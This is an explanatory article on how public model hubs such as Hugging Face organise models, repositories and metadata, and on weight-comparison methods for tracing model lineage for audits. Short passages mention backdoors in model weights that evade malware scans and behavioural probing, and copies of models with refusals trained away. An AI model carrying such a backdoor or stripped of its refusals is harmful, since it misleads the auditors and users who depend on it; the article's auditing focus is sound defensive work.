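# How Public AI Model Hubs Are Structured, and How Comparing Weights Helps to Find and Audit Models

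## What a model hub holds and what an audit needs to know

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload trained AI models and download other people's. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than 1.5 million models in 2025 and gained over 100,000 a month, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025). Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most uploaders adapt an existing model, and other people then adapt the result. Many uploaders write down little or nothing about what they did.

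A model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A model adapted from another usually keeps most of what the original's weights contained. Comparing two models' weights can therefore reveal an unrecorded relationship between them, and sometimes a change that someone wanted to hide.

### Inside one repository

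Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. The repository for Qwen3-8B, a language model from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, is fairly typical. It takes up 16.4 GB, nearly all of it weights, which Qwen split across five files.

Those five files are in the safetensors format. A safetensors file is a header followed by raw numbers, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* page explains, and it contains no executable code. By contrast, loading a file in the older pickle format can run an attacker's code, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns. People who run models on their own computers often download a GGUF file instead, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* page describes as a single file containing the weights, often in compressed number formats, and the information needed to use them.

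Qwen's 728-byte configuration file contains the name of the architecture, the number of layers (36), the width of the signal that passes between layers (4,096 numbers) and the number format, bfloat16, which takes two bytes per weight. The model's 8.2 billion weights therefore take up 16.4 GB, the size of the folder. Other files hold the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers and back.

The model card is a text page in which the uploader describes the model. Cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's online course. A block of tags at the top of the card includes `license`, `datasets` and `base_model`. Despite its name, `base_model` holds whatever model the uploader started from, which may itself be an adaptation of an older one. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page explains that uploaders can type the tags or use a form, that some software libraries add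 tags during the upload, and that the site works out the model's relationship to its `base_model` (fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy or merge) unless the uploader sets it.

| Part | Who fills it in | What anyone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The uploader | Malware scan |
| Configuration | Usually the training software | Malware scan; a serious error stops the model from loading |
| Card text | The uploader, if anyone | No routine check of accuracy |
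| `license` and `base_model` tags | The uploader, or software during the upload | No routine check of accuracy |
| Type of relationship | The site's software, or the uploader | No routine check of accuracy |
| Test scores | Anyone | A badge marks scores from verified runs |

Hugging Face scans every file for malware at every change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. The scan looks for hostile code, so a model with dangerous behaviour in its weights can pass it. According to the *Evaluation Results* page, only test scores from tests run on the company's own computing service can carry the "verified" badge.

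Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, collected the tags of 760,460 models in July 2024 and found many errors that a simple automatic check would have caught. In 675 cases, a model's `base_model` tag pointed to the model itself. One uploader had entered the same base model 64 times. Another 16,477 references gave a model's name without its owner, which can be ambiguous because repositories can share a name, as 40 do with "roberta-base". Stalnaker convincingly argues that these errors go unnoticed because a wrong `base_model` tag doesn't break anything, unlike a wrong entry in an ordinary program's list of required components. People occasionally repair tags. For example, in *add base model metadata*, a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed adding a missing tag on one model's page, and the change was accepted.

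### How one model becomes another

Most weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For example, a parent model might have a single matrix with rows (0.50, −0.20) and (0.10, 0.30).

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It can change any of the weights, generally by a little, so the rows might become (0.52, −0.21) and (0.10, 0.33). Subtracting the parent's weights from the child's gives the weight difference, here (0.02, −0.01) and (0.00, 0.03).

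LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the parent's matrices. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (0.01, 0.03) gives a change with rows (0.01, 0.03) and (0.02, 0.06). Adding this to the parent's rows, (0.50, −0.20) and (0.10, 0.30), gives (0.51, −0.17) and (0.12, 0.36).

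The lower row of that change is twice the upper one, so the change has rank one. (The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others.) Limiting the rank saves nothing on a toy matrix, but on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train, against 16.8 million for the full matrix. The adapter also leaves a trace in the weights. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) point out in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that a child made with a rank-16 adapter differs from its parent in each layer by a matrix of rank at most 16.

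Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which makes a smaller near-copy. If weights could only be multiples of 0.25, the parent's rows would round to (0.50, −0.25) and (0.00, 0.25). Real schemes round in the same way, but in much finer steps.

The hipfire project, which runs models on AMD graphics cards, offers a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B that takes up 4.1 GB, a quarter of the original's size. The copy's page wrongly lists it as "Finetuned", though nobody trained it further. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* shows uploaders how to label a quantized copy by hand. Presumably hipfire did not add this label, and the site's software did not recognise the file format.

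Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest method is to average them. Averaging the fine-tune and the LoRA child above gives (0.515, −0.19) and (0.11, 0.345).

### Families, trees and atlases

When someone adapts a model, the original is the parent and the result is the child. Children of the same parent are siblings. A base model is one that a developer trained from scratch, and a family is a base model and all its descendants. The research institute Ai2 publishes an unusually well-documented family. The *Olmo 3 1025 7B* page lists a base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final version trained by rewarding answers that a program can check. Ai2 published all four, so outsiders can download them and see what each stage of training changed.

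Horwitz and colleagues define a model tree as a diagram of such a family, with an arrow from each parent to each child. Every model has one parent except the base model at the root, which has none. Hugging Face model pages have a box, also called "Model tree", that the site fills in from the tags. On Unsloth's *Qwen3 8B Base* page, for instance, the box shows the parent and a count of 8 adapters and 113 fine-tunes made from that upload. The count omits adaptations whose uploaders left the tag empty.

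A merged model has at least two parents, so it doesn't fit in a tree. The model atlas of Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues is a graph of many families in which a model can have several parents but can't be its own ancestor. The atlas can also record each model's properties, such as its licence and accuracy, and details of each change, such as the training data. Most of the atlas is blank at present because few uploaders supply this information.

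### Weights as one long list

Write out the rows of every matrix in a model one after another and the whole model becomes a single list of numbers. For Qwen3-8B the list has 8.2 billion entries. If two models have the same architecture, their lists line up entry by entry, and an auditor can subtract one from the other or measure how far apart they are. (The neurons in each layer must also stand in the same order, which is normally true of a parent and child but not of models trained separately.)

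Three measures come up again and again. Take a model with only three weights, (1, 2, 3), and another with (2, 1, 3).

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Subtracting the lists gives (1, −1, 0). The squares of these entries add up to 2, so the distance is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Identical models have distance zero. The distance grows with the number of weights and with their size, so a distance of 5 means little by itself. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen measure the distance for each layer and then average over the layers.

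Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. To calculate it for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), we multiply the matching entries and add the products, which gives 2 + 2 + 9 = 13. We then divide by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is its distance from all zeros. Both lengths are √14, so the similarity is 13/14, or about 0.93. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and doubling every number in one model doesn't change it.

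Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average. Both averages are 2, so the lists become (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), and the result drops to 0.5. The cosine was high mainly because all six numbers were positive. Most weight matrices have an average close to zero, so the two measures nearly agree on them. But some smaller groups of weights are almost all positive, and on those even unrelated models can have a high cosine.

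### What an auditor asks

An auditor here is anyone who examines a public model they didn't make, such as a company that wants to use it, a safety researcher, or a developer who suspects that someone copied their work. Auditors want to know where the model came from, what it can do, and which licence terms bind them. They also want to know whether anyone added something harmful, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present), or trained away the parent model's refusals of dangerous requests. The licence terms often depend on the model's origin. For example, basecompute's *Qwen3-8B*, another compressed copy, comes with an Apache 2.0 licence "inherited from the base model", so an auditor can rely on that licence only if the claim of descent is true.

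*Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) is an early description of the problem. The idea comes from data lakes, the large stores where organisations keep files of every kind with patchy labels. The paper sets out four tasks: tracing an output back to its causes (attribution), working out which model came from which (versioning), search, and building shared tests for all of these (benchmarking). Its example is a user who wants a model to put legal documents into plain language. In September 2024 Hugging Face had 1,950 models tagged "summarization", and searching names and cards did not reliably show which of them had learned legal vocabulary.

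Pal and colleagues also wrote that checking model cards was "in its infancy". One certification scheme, then in development, aimed to confirm which data and algorithm had produced a model, but it depended on volunteers and could not check the data for backdoors. Progress since then looks slow. *ModelTables* (2025) still describes research on model lakes as being at an early stage, and *Diversed Model Discovery via Structured Table Discovery* (2026) describes documentation as often incomplete, inconsistent or hard to compare.

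### Four kinds of evidence

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen name metadata, architecture and weights as three main sources of information about a public model. A fourth source is the model's behaviour, meaning its responses when someone runs it.

Metadata, which covers the card and the tags, takes very little time to collect. Stalnaker gathered it for the whole site in four days. It is also the only source of some facts that can't be computed from the weights, such as the licence an uploader chose. Its value depends on the care and honesty of whoever wrote it.

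Architecture is nearly as easy to check. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* page shows how a short program can request the first eight bytes of a safetensors file, which give the length of the header, and then request only the header. The header lists the name and shape of every matrix, so there is no need to download the weights. If the shapes differ, the two models are probably not a plain parent and child, though one may still be a cut-down version of the other. Stalnaker found a chain of 39 models from one owner with names that count down from 39 layers to one. Matching shapes are very weak evidence that two models are related, since many unrelated developers use the same standard designs.

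Weights take more data to download, about 33 GB for Qwen3-8B and its parent together. But the auditor doesn't have to run either model, and doesn't always need all the files. The header also records where each matrix is stored, so the auditor can download a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from each model, at about 34 MB apiece, and compare just those. Weights are usually the best evidence of origin, and they show where somebody changed a model and by how much, but it is much harder to tell from them what a change does.

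Comparing weights also does not show changes elsewhere in the repository. In *Olmo 3 7B Instruct GGUF*, jondale published a compressed copy of an Ai2 model after editing its chat template, the text pattern that wraps each message before the model receives it. The edit was a harmless repair, and jondale documented it, but comparing only the weights would not show a harmful edit to the template either.

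Behaviour is the most direct evidence of what a model can do and whether it still refuses dangerous requests. An auditor can collect it by sending the model a set of fixed inputs, called probes, even when the weights are private. Each probe takes computing time, and the total grows with the number of models. Behaviour is weaker evidence of origin, because separate models trained on similar data can give similar answers. Probing is also an unreliable way to find a backdoor, because the model will behave normally on every probe that does not contain the trigger.

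## How the models on a hub form families

In late October 2026, the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 public models, more than four times as many as Stalnaker found in July 2024. Growth seems to have slowed a little. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 76,000 a month, compared with the 100,000 or more a month that Horwitz and colleagues reported for 2025. Deletions may explain some of the gap, since they lower the total but not the number of uploads. The figures for the first seven months of 2026 come from Hugging Face's summer report, as covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

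Some of these repositories contain no model, and most attract little interest. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,669,509 repositories on 28 February 2026. Of the 1.94 million that were at least about six months old, half were smaller than 300 MiB. Wu and colleagues dropped these because small repositories often had no model files, although a LoRA adapter can also be that small. Only 7% of the remaining repositories had two or more likes.

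### Building families from tags

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the families among all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. They collected the models' metadata and model cards, then used each `base_model` tag to draw an arrow from parent to child and record the type of change. They counted any group of models connected by arrows as a family.

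This method's accuracy depends on the tags. If an uploader leaves the tag empty, the model and everything made from it look like a separate family, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that many related models have no recorded link. They also put Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of the same release, in different families. This suits anyone comparing weights, because Qwen published each size as its own base model.

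One of their examples is the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 147 members in their snapshot: IBM's base model and 146 descendants, many from outside developers. The base model had 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own, and one had far more offspring than the other. The tree spanned five generations.

Laufer and colleagues also plotted the growth of the ten largest families. The families grow slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off, presumably when people move on to newer base models. The early part of the curve is unreliable for older families, because Hugging Face only began recording creation dates in March 2022 and gave every existing model the same date.

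A few lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long, but most are short. The data contain 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune. In 40,922 of these, the parent is itself a fine-tune, so about a fifth of the fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent. Only 6% have a recorded great-grandparent.

Some families are extremely wide, however. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of sibling fine-tunes, so at least one parent must have well over 1,000 fine-tunes. Dividing all 191,072 fine-tunes into families of 500 would give 124,750 pairs per family, or only about 48 million in total.

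### Siblings resemble each other in their metadata

Laufer and colleagues then measured how much related models resemble each other. They treated each model's metadata as text, counted the terms in it, and gave extra weight to terms that few models have. This turns each model into a list of numbers, and they measured the resemblance between two models by the cosine similarity of their lists. They sampled pairs of siblings, parents and children, grandparents and grandchildren, and more distant relatives, as well as random pairs. They used only fine-tuning links to identify relatives.

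Related models had much more similar metadata than random pairs did, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Laufer and colleagues compare metadata to DNA, but if each child inherited its parent's metadata with a few random changes, two siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent. The changes must therefore tend to go in the same direction. On average, a child's card is about half as long as its parent's. Children also list fewer languages, often only English, and about 30% of adapted models have cards that include the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Licences also tend to change in a consistent direction.

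Much of this resemblance may have more to do with software than with the models. Two people who use the same training library will often get the same automatic tags and the same card template. Siblings also share a `base_model` tag that names their parent, and the parent doesn't have that tag. If Laufer and colleagues left the tag in the text they compared, it guaranteed some of the resemblance between siblings. They found the same general pattern in the text of the cards and with two other measures of similarity, but shared templates affect the card text too.

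In the weights themselves, the usual pattern is probably the reverse, with siblings farther from each other than from their parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that separate training runs change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, roughly at right angles to each other. Suppose two people separately fine-tune the same parent, and each moves the weights a distance of 3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the siblings are then about 4.2 apart. But when one developer trains several versions with slightly different settings, the siblings' weights can be closer to each other than to the parent's, as Horwitz and colleagues point out.

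### Vision and language families have different shapes

Horwitz and colleagues studied about 314,000 models to see how many steps separate a model from the root of its family. Over 96% of vision models were one step away, meaning somebody had adapted them directly from a base model. Only 55% of language models were that close, and over 5% were at least five steps away. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that people who work on vision tend to switch to the newest base model, while people who work on language often keep refining models that others have already refined.

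There are also large differences in how people adapt models:

| Type of change | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Under 0.15% of models | Common |
| Adapters | Common for image generators, rare for classifiers | Common in newer families such as Llama 3 |
| Merging | Rare | About 35 times as common as in vision |

Size can't fully explain the first row, even though people have more reason to compress a large model. Flux, a family of image generators from Black Forest Labs, has 12 billion weights, more than the 8 billion of a popular Llama model, and still had few quantized copies. Horwitz and colleagues noticed one quantized Flux model with many downloads and guessed that quantizing image generators was about to become more common. They were probably right, since in late October 2026 a quantized image generator, Qwen-Image-2.1-Uncensored-Quantized, was on Hugging Face's trending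 list with 2.18 million downloads.

Adapters have also become more common among image generators. About half of the models made from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, were adapters. The share rose with each later version, and by the time of Flux nearly everyone used them. Audio developers rarely used adapters. Horwitz and colleagues see no good reason for this and suggest that audio developers could adopt the technique.

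Merging affects the shape of the whole graph because it joins families. Horwitz and colleagues drew part of the atlas, covering about 63,000 models, and almost a third of them belonged to a single connected group of language models. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were still much rarer than other kinds of adaptation. They speculate that if merging becomes more popular, nearly every model on the site could end up in one connected group. The term "family" would then be much less useful, at least for language models.

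Quantized copies almost never have children. Horwitz and colleagues analysed over 400,000 documented relationships and found that 99.41% of quantized models had none. The 13 quantized copies in the Granite family have none either. Compression usually makes a model slightly worse, so people who want to train or merge a model start from the full version. The percentage may not be exact, because Horwitz and colleagues also found models wrongly labelled "quantized" and quantized models with no label.

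Most models have no descendants. Horwitz and colleagues place 79% of models in groups that share a parent and have no children of their own. A typical family therefore has a few models that many people build on, each with many adaptations that nobody has developed further.

### Deleted parents

Sometimes a model's parent is no longer on the hub. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models listed as the source of other models, and 1,612 of these, nearly 5%, had disappeared from the site. Developers remove models for legal and commercial reasons, and the children's tags still refer to the missing parent.

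The worst case was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had published as `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`. Its removal broke 3,038 references. Horwitz and colleagues added the missing model back to their graph by hand, because its family would otherwise have looked like thousands of unrelated models.

Restoring a model's name in a graph doesn't restore its weights, which an auditor needs to compare parent and child. But people often download a popular base model and upload it again unchanged, so an identical copy may survive under another name. Horwitz and colleagues also mention their earlier work on recovering the weights a model had before fine-tuning.

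### A small share of models gets nearly all the downloads

Everyone who has measured downloads on Hugging Face finds that they are very concentrated, but one figure differs widely from the rest and is almost certainly wrong. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads. The site had about two million models at the time, so that would be about 30 models.

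Hugging Face's own figures rule this out. *Hugging Face State of Open Source Spring 2026*, a Korean summary of the company's spring report, puts the share of the top 200 models at 49.6%. The top 30 are among those 200, so they can't have had 95%. Kahana and colleagues may have used a different period, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. My best guess is that a percentage sign was mistakenly added to the fraction 0.0015. That fraction is 0.15%, or about 3,000 models, which would fit the other figures well.

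The summer figures show a similar but less extreme imbalance. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of repositories, about 44,000, had 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Downloads are also uneven within families. Kahana and colleagues found that two official releases of Qwen2.5-3B, the base model and Qwen's own instruction-following version, accounted for over 80% of the family's downloads, even though some obscure fine-tunes scored higher on tests.

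Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Wu and colleagues point out that they include automatic downloads by programs. In their sample of 66,909 models, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was a small detector of explicit images, which websites perhaps run for content moderation. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%.

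### Counting descendants' downloads

A model's own download count can also badly understate its influence. Horwitz and colleagues propose adding the downloads of all its descendants. For half of the models with children, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself.

On Hugging Face's trending list from late October 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 117,000 downloads. A compressed version from another group, ISTA-DASLab, had 1.38 million. Two more versions, labeled in their names as having the model's refusals removed, had about 36,000 between them. Together, the four models had about 1.53 million downloads, 13 times the original's count, and there were probably other descendants outside the list.

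The larger number is often more useful to an auditor, because a fault in the original could affect people who have only downloaded a copy. But Horwitz and colleagues overstate it by calling it the number of downloads that a model "causally affected". Without DeepSeek's model, many of the same people would have downloaded a compressed version of something else. The totals also can't be meaningfully added up across a family, because one download of a grandchild counts towards both its parent and its grandparent.

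### Which base models have the most descendants

Qwen's models now have the most descendants. In August 2026, 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) cited Hugging Face data showing over 150,000, far more than Google or Meta had. By 1 December there were over 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a news story about Hugging Face's autumn report. That is about 5% of all the models on Hugging Face.

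But Qwen is a line of models with many versions and sizes, so these 170,000 descendants belong to many separate families. A ranking of individual models can look different. In Laufer and colleagues' 2025 snapshot, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, one of the Flux image generators. This fits the pattern in vision families, where nearly everyone adapts the base model directly.

华尔街见闻 reports that in the first seven months of 2026, most new American open models with over 100 billion weights were fine-tunes, quantized copies or other conversions of Chinese models. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new repositories in that period, more than anyone else, and many of these held versions of models for their own hardware. The company name on a repository therefore doesn't reliably show who trained the original weights.

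### How many models have documentation

Published figures on documentation appear to contradict each other:

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 67% have a card | 1.86 million models; any card counts, however short | Laufer and colleagues |
| Over 50% have no card | A site with over 1.5 million models | Horwitz and colleagues |
| Over 60% have no card | Repeated from the group's earlier papers | Horwitz and colleagues |
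| Under 30% name a parent | The same site of over 1.5 million models | Horwitz and colleagues |

The different dates probably don't explain this. If over half of 1.5 million models had no card, there were fewer than 750,000 cards. Laufer and colleagues found 1,247,149 cards when the site had 1.86 million models. So about 500,000 cards would have had to appear while the site gained only 360,000 models. People do add cards to old models, but probably not on that scale.

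The definitions probably differ, although Horwitz and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a model had no card. The 60% figure may also have two meanings. Horwitz and colleagues use it in one place for the share of models without cards, and elsewhere write that over 60% of the atlas is unknown, mainly because uploaders don't name a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite it as the share of models with no recorded parent.

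Laufer and colleagues' 67% is the more convincing figure for cards, because they tried to download every model's card and report how many they got. The figure for parents fits the other data reasonably well. When Horwitz and colleagues removed every model with no recorded parent or child from a set of 1.3 million, about 400,000 (31%) were left. So in 2025 roughly two thirds of models had a card, but fewer than a third named a parent.

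A model card may contain little information. The median card in Laufer and colleagues' data was about 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters. Horwitz and colleagues found accuracy reported for fewer than 15% of models and licence details for only 8%. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to papers.

Laufer and colleagues also found that nearly every model with recorded relatives had a card. This is largely because the `base_model` tag is part of the card, so an uploader who writes no card usually records no parent. The family sizes, depths and shapes measured so far therefore describe only the documented part of Hugging Face, and nobody knows how many models with no recorded relatives belong to the same families.

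## Reconstructing family trees by comparing weights

Fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face name a parent, but anyone can download their weights. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to infer the missing parents from the weights. This works very well on small, tidy collections. On real families from the hub, the best published method finds about four in five parent-child links, and it needs upload dates as well as weights.

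### Why relatives' weights line up

Each neuron in a neural network layer multiplies the layer's inputs by its own row of weights, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer. Reordering the neurons does not change what the network does, as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. One neuron has weights (1, 2), the other has (3, −1), and the output is 5 times the one neuron's total plus 4 times the other's. For the input (1, 1), the neurons produce 3 and 2, so the output is 15 + 8 = 23. Now swap the neurons, so that the rows are (3, −1) and (1, 2) and the output weights are (4, 5). The neurons produce 2 and 3, and the output is 8 + 15 = 23 again. The same thing happens for every input. But the list of weights has changed from (1, 2, 3, −1, 5, 4) to (3, −1, 1, 2, 4, 5). The distance between these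 lists is about 5.3, which is large for lists of length 7.5. (Real networks also apply a simple function to each total, but every neuron in the layer uses the same one, so this doesn't affect the argument.)

Ten neurons in a layer can be arranged in over 3.6 million orders. Two developers who train the same architecture separately, even on the same data, start from different random numbers and will almost certainly end up with different orders. Their models may behave alike, but comparing the weights entry by entry won't show it.

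Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the neurons stay in the same order. Horwitz and colleagues point out that this holds at every generation, so a whole family normally keeps the neuron order of its base model. The distance between two models' weights is therefore a reasonable guide to how closely they are related within a family. Distances between families are large, which makes it possible to separate families that share an architecture.

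File conversion can accidentally break the pattern. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the program for converting Llama-type models to the GGUF format reorders the rows of some matrices. Anyone who compares a GGUF copy with its original has to undo the reordering first.

### How MoTHer measures distance and direction

*Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) was an early attempt to identify a fine-tuned model's parent from several candidates. The method had to run sample inputs through the models, which takes a lot of computing, and it did not produce a family tree.

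Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen developed Model Tree Heritage Recovery (MoTHer) to recover whole family trees from weights alone. For every pair of models, the method must determine whether one derives directly from the other and, if so, which came first.

To find the connections, MoTHer uses one of two distances. For full fine-tuning, it uses the Euclidean distance between two models' weights, averaged over the layers. In a test family of 21 models spanning three generations, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree.

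For LoRA models, MoTHer measures the distance between two models by subtracting one's weights from the other's, finding the rank of the difference in each layer, and taking the highest rank. With rank-16 adapters, a child is at most 16 away from its parent, but two siblings can be up to 32 apart because their difference combines two adapters. In practice, rounding errors give almost any matrix full rank, so MoTHer counts only the components of the difference that are larger than a small threshold.

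Neither distance shows which of two models was derived from the other, since A is as far from B as B is from A. To work that out, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which measures how much of a list's spread comes from a few extreme values. Kurtosis is calculated by subtracting the list's average from every entry, then dividing the average fourth power of the results by the square of their average square. For example, (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) both have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, but the first has a kurtosis of 1 and the second has a kurtosis of 4. A model's score is the sum of the kurtosis values of its layers.

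Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen found that the kurtosis of a model's weights rises almost steadily while a base model trains and falls almost steadily during fine-tuning, so a parent should have higher kurtosis than its fine-tune. They offer only an intuition for this, which is that broad data requires more varied weights, including more extreme ones, than a narrow task does. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis behaved consistently. Even kurtosis became inconsistent when they fine-tuned in such large steps that the training failed.

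The user has to specify which kind of training produced each model. If a developer continued a base model's general training, kurtosis should rise from parent to child, so MoTHer reverses the test.

### Building the tree

MoTHer then puts the pieces together:

1. It sorts the models into families by grouping those with small distances between them.
2. Within each family, it gives every possible arrow from one model to another a cost. The cost is the distance, plus a penalty if the arrow runs against the kurtosis scores. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance.
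3. It finds the cheapest set of arrows that joins the whole family into one model tree. Mathematicians call this the minimum directed spanning tree.

The Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm, a standard method, finds this tree. For each model, it selects the incoming arrow with the lowest value. If some of the selected arrows form a loop, the algorithm treats the loop as a single model, connects it to the rest in the way that adds least to the total, and drops the arrow in the loop that this connection makes unnecessary.

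Suppose a parent P has two children, A and B. Each child's weight difference has length 1, and the two differences are at right angles, as is roughly the case when unconnected developers fine-tune the same model. A also has a child, C, at a distance of 0.5 in a third direction. The middle column of this table gives all the distances:

| Pair | A and B from separate developers | A and B from one sweep |
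|---|---|---|
| P and A | 1 | 1 |
| P and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P and C | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Linking A with C, P with A, and P with B connects all four models with the smallest total distance, 2.5. These are the true links. MoTHer also gets their directions right if P has the highest kurtosis and C has a lower kurtosis than A. If A's kurtosis is slightly higher than P's, the links stay the same, but MoTHer makes A the root and P its child.

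Now suppose that A and B come from a hyperparameter sweep, in which one developer trains several versions with slightly different settings. Their weight differences now point in nearly the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9, and the distance between A and B falls to 0.45 (right-hand column). The tree with the smallest total distance links A with B, A with C, and P with only one of the siblings. Its total is 1.95, which is lower than the true tree's, so one sibling wrongly becomes the other's child. The kurtosis penalty can't prevent this because one of the two possible arrows between A and B always matches the scores.

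If two siblings are equally far from their parent, they are closer to each other than to the parent when their weight changes have a correlation above 0.5. Even siblings that differ only in their random seed may not be this close. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen fine-tuned a vision model three times with identical settings and different seeds, and the siblings were farther from each other than from the parent.

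### How well MoTHer works

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen trained over 500 models to test the method. Most are in four sets of 105, each with five families. The roots are five unrelated vision models with the same architecture, so architecture can't be used to tell the families apart. Each root has four children, and each child has four of its own. There is also a deeper family of 121 models over five generations, and a family of 21 with a different architecture, ResNet.

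A link counted as correct only if both the connection and the direction were right:

| Models | Share of links correct |
|---|---|
| LoRA, various ranks | 1.00 |
| LoRA, all rank 16 | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.94 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning mixed | 0.83 or 0.90 |
| Five generations, full fine-tuning | 0.79 |
| ResNet | 1.00 |

The mixed set has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its results table lists 0.9 for each of the five families and 0.83 overall, while the text gives 0.9 for the whole set. For the other sets, the overall figure in the table is the average of the five family scores, but five scores of 0.9 can't average 0.83, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

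MoTHer can't use the rank distance on the mixed set because full fine-tuning changes every layer by a matrix of full rank, which probably explains why this set was the hardest of the four. Replacing the rank distance with the ordinary distance on the LoRA models of various ranks lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.78.

The method tolerates some damage to the weights. On another set of fully fine-tuned models, MoTHer found 89% of the links. Setting 90% of every model's weights to zero reduced this to 85%, and setting 99% to zero reduced it to 68%. Guessing would find about 5%. Quantizing half the models lowered the share found by less than one percentage point.

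Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen also tested MoTHer on five versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 to 1.5, whose model cards describe how they descend from one another. MoTHer recovered three of the four links correctly. It placed version 1.4 below version 1.3, but the two are siblings. The error came from the distance between weights, as in the sweep example, and the direction score was correct. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Origin of Llamas*, reports a perfect reconstruction of the Llama 2 family.

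These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made nearly all of the models themselves and gave MoTHer the number of families and the kind of training each model had received. The collection had no duplicates or missing parents.

### The atlas algorithm

For the model atlas, Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on parts of three real families from Hugging Face. It got 33% of the links right for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 19% for Llama-3.2-1B and 51% for Stable Diffusion 2. In the Llama family, giving every model the same popular parent did better, at 25%.

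They then wrote a new algorithm around the habits of people who upload models. It goes through the models in order of upload date and finds parents for each one, using these rules:

- **Upload times.** A parent must be older than its child. This was true of 99.73% of the parent–child pairs in over 400,000 documented relationships.
- **Quantized copies.** A quantized copy can't be a parent. Its weights are so close to the original's that both are almost equally far from any third model, so distance can't show which of them somebody fine-tuned. The original is the safer choice, since quantized copies almost never have children. The algorithm recognises them by their number format, because the labels on the site are sometimes wrong.
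- **Duplicates.** If the distance between two models is zero, the algorithm keeps one as a possible parent and treats the other as childless.
- **Merges.** A model can have several parents. Popular merging programs usually list the parents in the model card, and the algorithm copies them from there.
- **Chains and sweeps.** For each remaining model, the algorithm examines up to five nearest neighbours to decide whether the model belongs to a chain or a sweep.

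A chain arises when a developer uploads several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in one training run. Each checkpoint should be the parent of the next, whereas the models in a sweep should all have the same parent. Horwitz and colleagues call the first pattern a snake and the second a fan. The two are easy to confuse because the models in both have very similar weights.

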